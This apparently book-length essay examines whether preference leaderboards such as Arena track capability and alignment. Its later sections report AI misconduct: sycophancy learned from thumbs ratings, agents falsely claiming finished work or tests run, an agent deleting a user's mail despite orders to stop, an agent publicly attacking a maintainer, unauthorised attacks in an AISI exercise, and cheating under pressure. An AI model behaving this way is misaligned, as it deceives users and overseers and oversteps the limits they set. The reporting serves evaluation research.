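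Arena has also adopted rules that limit its discretion. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has started, and Arena will publish the score. At least one model in every battle must be public, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. Arena adjusts the scores for how often each model appears and publishes the code that calculates them.

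Outsiders who have the code and the votes can check Arena's calculations. In mid-2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. The April 2026 policy no longer includes this promise. It mentions only "a fraction of the data collected", which may or may not include every vote. Even a complete set of public votes wouldn't show which private versions a developer withdrew or what they scored.

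## Whether preferred models are more capable

Arena's ranking would still measure only what voters like even if Arena removed every hostile vote and published every private test. To find out whether popular models are also more capable, researchers have to compare people's preferences with independent evidence, such as known answers, benchmark scores or the time people take to finish their work.

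### How Arena adjusts for style

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's far more expensive Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th. Many users found this inconsistent with their experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) examined whether voters were rewarding long answers and heavy formatting, and introduced an adjustment called style control.

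Style control adds a term for each feature of style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ × difference in style

For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, a difference of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers than between long ones. The value is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The software uses similar terms for lists, headings and bold text. It estimates the style coefficients (γ) and the models' scores from the same votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the coefficient for length rises and the scores of models that write long answers fall.

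| Feature | Coefficient, all features together | Coefficient, formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

LMSYS rescaled the differences so that the coefficients are comparable. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes in an otherwise even contest. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale. No single formatting feature would raise the share above 51%. Lists seem to matter more when the formula doesn't include length, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

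The adjustment moved some models a long way, both on the full leaderboard and on a separate list for hard prompts:

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

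Arena later adjusted for emoji and tone as well, using a Google model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

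### When style is part of quality

It's reasonable to prefer a recipe with numbered steps, because the steps make it easier to cook from. A preference for longer answers is harder to interpret, since a longer answer may be padded or may include something the shorter one left out. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a model that reasons step by step, which can make its answer both longer and better.

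Suppose model A's answers are one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their battles. Style control would reduce this to about 54%. That is the fairer figure if the extra text is padding, but if the text contains a necessary step in a proof, the adjustment removes credit for something that makes A good. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from votes alone, but they could by showing voters the same answer with and without padding. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

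Votes by researchers provide a partial test of whether people prefer longer answers for their content or their length. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard on which researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. Longer answers did better there (coefficient 0.141). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and added a measure of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. An answer with one standard deviation more unique content was 4.2 percentage points more likely to win, and length no longer had a significant effect. These voters seem to have liked the additional content more than the length itself. However, the measure doesn't check whether the additions are true, and Arena's voters may behave differently.

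### Recognising a model by its style

Arena measured only the traits it thought of, formatting and tone. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for traits automatically. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers from two models and proposes ways they differ, such as "formal" versus "friendly". Two other language models then judge which answer in each new pair is friendlier, seeing the pair in both orders. The system discards traits that barely separate the models or that the judges disagree on too often, then looks for new traits in the pairs it still gets wrong.

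On Chatbot Arena conversations, the system found that Meta's Llama 3 70B was funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, gave more examples and used more typographic emphasis. GPT-4 and Claude commented more on ethics and on their own limitations. Using ten such traits, a simple statistical model correctly identified which language model wrote an answer 80% of the time and predicted which answer the voter preferred 61% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tasks.

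The 80% figure suggests that a voter who knows these traits could often identify the models despite Arena's blinding. The 61% is less impressive, but individual votes are hard to predict. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a check of 100 votes on Arena's leaderboard for models that search the web, three experts agreed with the original voters only 68% of the time, excluding ties. The traits therefore predict votes almost as well as the experts did, though the two figures come from different data.

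VibeCheck doesn't measure accuracy. When Dunlap and colleagues tested it on answers by ChatGPT and by people, it found most of the differences that human readers had noticed, but it missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts.

### How often voters choose the wrong answer

Mathematics questions allow a direct test, because researchers can check which answers are right. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. They found 2,773 mathematics prompts with a definite answer and used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark both replies to each. They kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models' marks agreed. The 630 they dropped were probably harder, so voters may have done worse on those.

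In 23% of the remaining battles, one answer was right and the other was wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. The other 26% may include some ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. Voters often made mistakes on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

Both answers were right in 67% of the battles, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those. That is about 800 battles, compared with fewer than 500 in which only one answer was right. Most of the decisive votes in this sample therefore couldn't have been for a correct answer over a wrong one. Voters may have preferred the clearer explanation, which is valuable to a student but of little use to an engineer who wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes.

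Even a mild preference for one model's style can outweigh a real difference in accuracy. Suppose only model A is right on 15% of questions and only model B is right on 8%, which adds up to the 23% in the data. Counting the 26% as votes for the wrong answer, A's lead from correctness is

(0.15 − 0.08) × (0.74 − 0.26) = 3.4 percentage points

Now suppose voters prefer B's style 55% of the time when both answers are right. B's lead from style is

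0.67 × 0.56 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 3.8 percentage points

B would finish slightly ahead, although A is right seven percentage points more often. This problem gets worse as models improve, unless voters also ask harder questions. If two models each get 98% of the questions right, one will be right and the other wrong in at most 4% of battles, and only those battles can reveal a difference in accuracy.

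Voters also pick winners when there is almost nothing to judge. The data contained over 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of those battles. As with the identical potato chips, these choices mostly add noise, although some voters may really have preferred a warmer reply.

A much smaller experiment gave a similar result for correctness. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of conversations and rated 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preference matched a language model's assessment of correctness 41 times, or 72% (plausible range 59% to 82%). The model's assessments may also be wrong.

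### Whether experts do better

A voter who doesn't know the answer can look for signs of care, such as references. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and missed factual errors in answers that had them.

Miroyan and colleagues found the same tendency in Search Arena's votes. They used a language model to check whether each cited web page supported the claim next to it. Voters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones. SciArena's researchers behaved very differently:

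| Feature of the answer | Effect on votes in Search Arena | Effect on votes in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Citations that don't support it | 0.27 | −0.15 |

(The last figure for SciArena includes citations that contradict the claim.)

SciArena's first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. When they judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second expert in a similar field agreed with them 82% of the time. The four computer science students barely agreed with each other on open-ended questions, perhaps because judging those answers depends more on taste than judging answers about published research.

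Expertise could plausibly explain the difference between the two leaderboards, but SciArena also reduces distractions for voters by removing most formatting and giving both models the same papers to work from. A scientific subject doesn't prevent such distractions on its own. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that on another platform, ScienceArena, the number of citations had an almost decisive effect on votes for literature reviews.

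When Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, SciArena's voters preferred answers with fewer total citations but more distinct papers. In a second set of 169 comparisons, judges with doctoral training marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. The judges could see these mismatches without opening the cited papers, so marking them down doesn't show that they checked the sources.

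Non-experts can also judge facts to some extent. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had paid workers assess political statements and claims about COVID-19. Averaging their ratings brought the result closer to the experts' verdicts, and workers who returned for later rounds usually did better than new ones. Workers' confidence in their ratings didn't make the combined result more accurate, so giving confident voters more weight would not help.

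These comparisons don't isolate the effect of checking time. An expert may recognise a false claim at once, or may be more willing to look it up. To separate these explanations, a researcher could give experts and non-experts the same answers and vary how long each group has to check them.

### Agreement with benchmarks

Arena scores are strongly related to benchmark results, which suggests that voters reward more than style. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) fitted a statistical model to Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and found that voters tended to prefer answers from models with high benchmark scores. Caoui then estimated how much users gained from the new models that appeared between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. Tone, readability and formatting mattered more for practical advice,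 where they accounted for 44%.

The relationship also depends on the kind of benchmark. High scores on knowledge tests were associated with more votes on every kind of prompt. High coding scores were associated with more votes on mathematics and programming prompts but fewer on writing and casual conversation. Models that reason at length also received fewer votes than their benchmark scores would predict, which Caoui attributes to the wait for an answer.

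*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a similar pattern in 13 models. It reduced many benchmark results to eight skills. The average of the eight was strongly related to Arena scores, but factual precision and deep reasoning were only weakly related. The paper attributes this to voters' preference for fluency, brevity and apparent confidence. Brevity seems an unlikely explanation, since Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers. Thirteen models are also too few to measure eight relationships well.

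The ranking of the best models can change completely from one test to another. *LivingArena* (2026) compared Arena's scores from 10 June 2026 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and with results from its own contest, in which models probe one another for gaps in their knowledge.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Arena | LivingArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 | 1688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 | 1430 |
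| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 | 1492 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 91.5 | 1457 | 1559 |

The top three models on MMLU-Pro are in reverse order on Arena. But they are within two points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and their largest gap on Arena is 24 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% for the higher-rated model. Correlations are often low among such similar models because small differences and noise decide the order. Across ten models, LivingArena's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with Arena's, which isn't statistically significant. Across all the models on Arena, from 2023 to the present, the correlation with benchmarks would almost certainly be much higher, since newer models are better at nearly everything.

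Replacing human voters with a language model also changes how models rank. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had language models compare many models' answers with one fixed model's. The resulting rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.48 with Arena's, so about 26% of pairs were in the opposite order. Earlier work reported much closer agreement for ArenaHard, which also uses a model as the judge. The disagreement doesn't show whether the people or the model judges were more accurate.

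A ranking for one kind of task can be more useful than the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models in each. The ranking for processing and analysing data correlated at only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. It was fourth when the researchers ranked models by correct answers, so its rank in the mathematics votes was a much better guide to its mathematical ability than its overall rank.

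### Different winners for different languages

A panel that matched the population in age, language and occupation would correct the imbalance in Arena's crowd. But the panel's average preference could still favour a model that one group dislikes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose choosing several models to avoid this.

A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins on average at least half its votes against any rival. An operator could use it to decide which model answers each request. If one model beats every other, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a third. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such a cycle, because it gives each model a single score.

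The ordinary lottery pools everyone's votes, so a large group can outweigh a small one. To address this, Khalaf and colleagues also define a robust lottery, which makes the worst result for any group as good as possible. In their invented example, English speakers prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers prefer A to B and B to C by the same margin, but prefer C to A.

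If most votes come from English speakers, the pooled lottery always picks A. Spanish speakers would then prefer C to the model they get 80% of the time. The robust lottery uses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Against C, Spanish speakers would now choose the lottery's model

⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 80% = 40%

of the time, instead of 20%. English speakers pay for this, because B sometimes replaces their favourite. Against A, the lottery's model would win 40% of their votes, whereas always using A would give an even 50%.

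The researchers divided real Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. The pooled lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery used Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. None of these models was the safest choice for all four groups.

The votes don't show why the groups differ. Speakers of one language may have different tastes, ask different questions or get worse answers from a model that works poorly in their language. An operator who can see that a prompt is in Spanish can send it to the model that Spanish speakers prefer, instead of choosing a model by lottery.

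### Feeling faster and being faster

Users often judge a model by how much time it seems to save them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this impression in a trial. Willison reported that METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, but believed it had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown. The slowdown came from a small group using early-2025 tools, and its plausible range almost reaches zero, while the gap between belief and measurement was very large.

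The slowdown no longer describes AI's effect well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new participants took 4% less. Both results are uncertain. The plausible range is from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

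METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because programmers left out some of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held tasks back to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to not submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. If AI halved the time for three of a programmer's ten equally long tasks and made no difference to the rest, it would save 15% of the programmer's time. But if the programmer withheld those three tasks, the measured saving would be zero.

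Other programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and some ran several AI agents at once, which made their time hard to record. METR therefore considers its new figures very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, though it believes AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026.

People's estimates of AI's benefit also depend on what they are asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One possible reason is that people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive dashboard that nobody needs. Seven respondents claimed at least ten times the value on two or more questions. METR could examine the published work of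 two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they don't show how well people choose between two models. Someone who overestimates every model's benefit by the same amount will still rank them correctly. But people may overestimate the benefit of a model that feels easy to work with more than that of a model that saves more time. Participants in Morabito and colleagues' study likewise changed their opinion of a model with little regard to the quality of the work they had produced with it.

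### Which tasks votes can measure

When judging a bedtime story, a joke or the tone of a condolence letter, a writer mostly wants to know what readers prefer. Length and warmth are part of the quality of such writing, so adjusting a ranking for them could make it less useful. The main risk is asking the wrong readers. A children's publisher, for example, should ask parents and children rather than rely on Arena's voters.

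Preference is a fair proxy for capability when voters can check the important parts of an answer by reading it or trying it out. A bilingual voter can compare a translation with the original, and a programmer can run a short script. Most people can tell whether a summary of their own email is accurate. Voters will still make mistakes, but a large difference in votes probably reflects a difference in ability, especially if the ranking covers only that kind of task.

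The proxy fails when voters can't recognise wrong answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for how a judge's errors distort a model's measured accuracy. They use it to correct language models that act as judges, taking human verdicts as the truth, but it works for human judges too if someone else knows the right answers. If a judge accepts a share a of the right answers and rejects a share r of the wrong ones, then

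share of answers accepted = true accuracy × (a + r − 1) + (1 − r)

The table shows the share of answers that a judge accepts from two models, assuming the judge accepts 90% of the right ones.

| Wrong answers the judge catches | Model that is right 60% of the time | Model that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% |
| 50% | 74% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a stronger and a weaker model will look equally accurate. Adding more judges like this would measure the 90% more precisely but would not show which model is better. The weaker model can score higher if its mistakes are also better written.

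Voters are most likely to reach this point with long proofs, medical advice, literature reviews and large programs whose faults appear only after months of use. The point also shifts as models improve, because a voter who could spot an older model's mistakes may miss its successor's rarer and subtler ones. Running the program's tests or reading the cited papers can then reveal more than collecting more votes.

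## What users and voters can tell about alignment

Many alignment faults never appear in the text of an answer, unlike flaws in a proof, which voters at least have the chance to read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Investigating models for misalignment* that an alignment test, unlike a capability test, has to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. Most ordinary conversations offer no such opportunity, so they can go well even if the model is misaligned.

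### Which faults people notice and which they like

Votes and complaints are good evidence about faults such as rudeness and needless refusal, because these are easy to notice and almost everyone dislikes them. Someone who asks a harmless question about medicine doses and gets a lecture will vote for the other answer.

Flattery is just as visible, but people may enjoy it. If a chatbot calls a bad business plan brilliant, the plan's owner may see no reason to object. Similarly, a fraudster who asks for a fake bank email will be satisfied with a convincing one. The person who makes a request is therefore a poor judge of whether the model should have refused. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the firm's index of how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

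Other faults don't appear in the conversation at all, or appear there as good news.

| Fault | What the user sees | Likely effect on the verdict | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness or needless refusal | The fault itself | Lower | Reading the answer |
| Flattery | Praise or agreement | Often higher | Asking again from the opposite point of view |
| Help with a harmful request | A useful answer | Higher | A judge other than the requester |
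| False claim of finished work | A report of success | Higher until someone checks | The work itself or a log of the model's actions |
| Action without permission | Possibly nothing | None until damage appears | A log of the model's actions |
| Different conduct under test | Nothing | None | Comparing tests with real use |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation in late April and followed it with *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

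OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the training software scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

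A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

w × main signal + (1 − w) × thumbs signal

For example, a frank answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs ratings have the remaining 0.2, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A moderate change in the weights can therefore teach the model to flatter, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

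The update then generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's own experts also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

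OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' unease, and it decided to release the model. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

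### Why the ratings missed what users noticed

The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, and the model had been trained partly on those ratings. A good result could mean that the model had become more useful, or only that it had learned to get more thumbs-up.

A rating also covers one answer at a time. A user may enjoy praise at first but grow suspicious after seeing every idea praised. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which resulted in answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

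Flattery is probably also easier to recognise when it is addressed to others. A person may accept praise for their own plan but find the same praise absurd in a screenshot about a stranger's terrible plan. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT every week, so the public could find and share many such examples within a weekend. People cannot use a thumbs button to report that an answer they enjoyed was part of a worrying pattern.

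Expert testers, and later the public, had therefore noticed the fault through informal impressions. But the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI's account doesn't include how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose 10 out of 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers are uneasy about eight of those and about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Of the 35 updates that made testers uneasy, eight, or 23%, would then have a serious fault. That is too low to justify rejecting an update immediately, but it is more than twice the original 10% risk and a good reason to spend a few days looking for the cause.

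OpenAI now treats behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", and the commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* called it "paper thin". Willison was delighted with the detail in the second explanation, which he compared to an engineering report on a service outage. Only OpenAI can know how strongly its testers objected.

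### Earlier problems with training on approval

Researchers had known for years that a system trained on human approval may learn to look good instead of doing well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes training simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips was better. OpenAI reported at the time that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to the evaluators to be holding it.

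Language models can also win users' approval by agreeing with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined human preference data of the kind used for training and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models trained to imitate their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

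In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers, before and after the model was trained on human approval. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. The experiment used older models, but it shows that approval can rise while accuracy stays the same.

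### Experiments on liking for flattery

More recent experiments have tested whether people prefer flattery when they discuss their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

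They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show whether relationships suffered.

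Research on political topics found a similar result. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them, and short conversations with these chatbots made their opinions more extreme and more certain. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking users whether a model is biased would therefore have produced the wrong ranking.

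Agreeing with users can raise or lower their trust in a chatbot, depending on how friendly it is. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, ran an experiment with 224 people that independently varied whether the chatbot was friendly and whether it adapted its opinion to the user's. Agreement made a friendly chatbot seem less genuine and reduced trust in it, but made a more reserved one seem more genuine and increased trust. If this result holds more widely, users will notice a gushing model like the April version of GPT-4o sooner than one that agrees with them in a calm, professional tone.

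Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers warned people who were discussing personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot, but the warning barely lowered their ratings of the chatbot's answers and didn't reduce its influence.

Hiding a model's name doesn't keep flattery from influencing votes, because the flattery is in the answer. Arena's voters type their own prompts, so they are also the people being flattered. Someone with no stake in the answer would be a better judge. A user can also test for flattery by describing the same quarrel in two separate conversations, once from each person's side. If the user gets full agreement both times, at least one of the answers is flattery. It is best to turn off the chatbot's memory first, because OpenAI has found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

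### Faults that leave no trace in the answer

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can send email or edit files as well as write text. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used an agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026, she connected it to her real inbox, which was much larger, and told it to suggest what to delete but to do nothing until she approved. The agent began deleting mail and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

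Although Yue is an expert, weeks of good experience had made her overconfident. The agent had probably lost her instruction when its software compressed the huge inbox to fit into the model's working memory. The test inbox had been small enough not to need compression. She noticed the failure because she saw the mail disappearing. If the agent had deleted ten old messages overnight, she might never have known.

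Models sometimes harm people other than their users. Anthropic (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The owner could have been satisfied with the agent until the volunteer complained.

False reports of success are harder to catch, because the user has to doubt a report they were hoping for. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks sometimes using a group of agents normally and sometimes trying to make them fail. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer contradicted them. The researchers discovered this by comparing the reports with the system itself.

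*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to grade 8,600 real coding sessions against written rules, and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. The rules classed misconduct as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that was hard to reverse.

Suppose a programmer notices one in five of these false reports. The chance of noticing one in any session is 0.4%, and over 50 sessions it is

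1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

Four out of five such programmers could honestly recommend the agent and say it had never misled them. Their testimonials would still be wrong, no matter how many there were.

A false claim of success can even win votes. Suppose two agents are equally good on 90% of tasks and both fail on the other 10%. Agent A admits its failures, and agent B claims to have finished. If nobody checks, and users prefer the claim of success 90% of the time, B wins

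0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 54%

of the votes, a lead of about 28 points on Arena's scale. If users who check prefer the honest agent just as strongly, half of all users have to check before B loses its advantage.

### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena published its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure some of these hidden faults. It compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used agents for their own work. According to IT之家, the index focuses on whether models do things the user didn't ask for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even the best deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

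The underlying platform, Agent Arena, dates from June. It randomly assigns a model to each session and records what happens, rather than asking people to choose between two answers (Arena, 2026). It then compares each model's average result with the average across all models. Without random assignment, people might give their hardest jobs to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse.

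Agent Arena launched with five signals. Three depended on the user and recorded whether they marked the task as a success, whether their praise outnumbered their complaints, and whether they accepted the agent's attempt to correct a mistake. The other two came from the computer and recorded how many commands the agent needed to recover from an error and its attempts to use tools that didn't exist.

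Like votes, the three user signals depend on what the user believes. Arena had already noticed agents that left part of a job undone but presented all of it as complete, which it called "Bluffing". A user who believes the bluff may click "approve" and thank the agent, in which case the session counts as a success on two of the signals. Detecting the bluff requires comparing the agent's claim with a record of what it did. For example, if an agent claims that all tests passed but the log contains no command that ran them, the claim is false.

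The alignment ranking also differs from the capability rankings. In October, several OpenAI models were near the top for alignment and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, according to IT之家. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the highest-scoring models for alignment, was 13th. The exact places aren't comparable because the two lists are six weeks apart and cover different numbers of models. But someone who chose an agent from the coding list alone would have missed the alignment results, which Arena considers important enough to rank separately.

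The 90,000 sessions cover 27 models, an average of about 3,300 each. That is enough to distinguish a model that commits a fault in 1% of sessions from one that commits it in 2%, because the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.6 percentage points. It is far too few to detect very rare faults reliably. If a model did something disastrous once in 10,000 sessions, a sample of 3,300 would have a 72% chance of containing no case.

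A major advantage of real sessions over staged tests is that they give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. Arena argued in its funding announcement, quoted by IT之家, that a fixed test stops working once a model detects the test. However, people doing their own work rarely give a model a strong temptation to misbehave, and readers can't tell from a log whether an agent broke a rule knowingly or by mistake.

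The people or models that grade the sessions can also make mistakes. Reading 90,000 sessions is impractical for people, but language models have biases. Arena found that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. If a model does the grading, an outside check would need to compare its verdicts with those of people who have studied the same logs. The index also has the same conflict of interest as Arena's older leaderboards.

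Staged tests can tempt models to misbehave in ways that ordinary work does not. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and pressure that grew over several turns. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. These results depend heavily on how strongly the scenarios push a model towards misconduct, so the 8.0% is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent will cheat.

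### What a model says it would do

Asking a model about its values doesn't reliably show how it will behave, because models don't always act on the principles they state. A model might tell a tester that attacking a stranger's computer is wrong and still do it in another setting.

After one of its own tests went wrong, UK AISI found a gap between what a model said and what it did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet during the cybersecurity exercise, and that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately about such an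 attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The same gap has appeared across many models. Feedbagel's *New Benchmark Reveals High Rates of Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* summarises a test of 12 models in 40 scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule helped an agent reach its performance target. The models broke the rules in 1.3% to 71.4% of cases. When the researchers separately asked them to evaluate their actions, the models identified them as unethical. Yue's agent likewise answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it" when she asked about her instruction.

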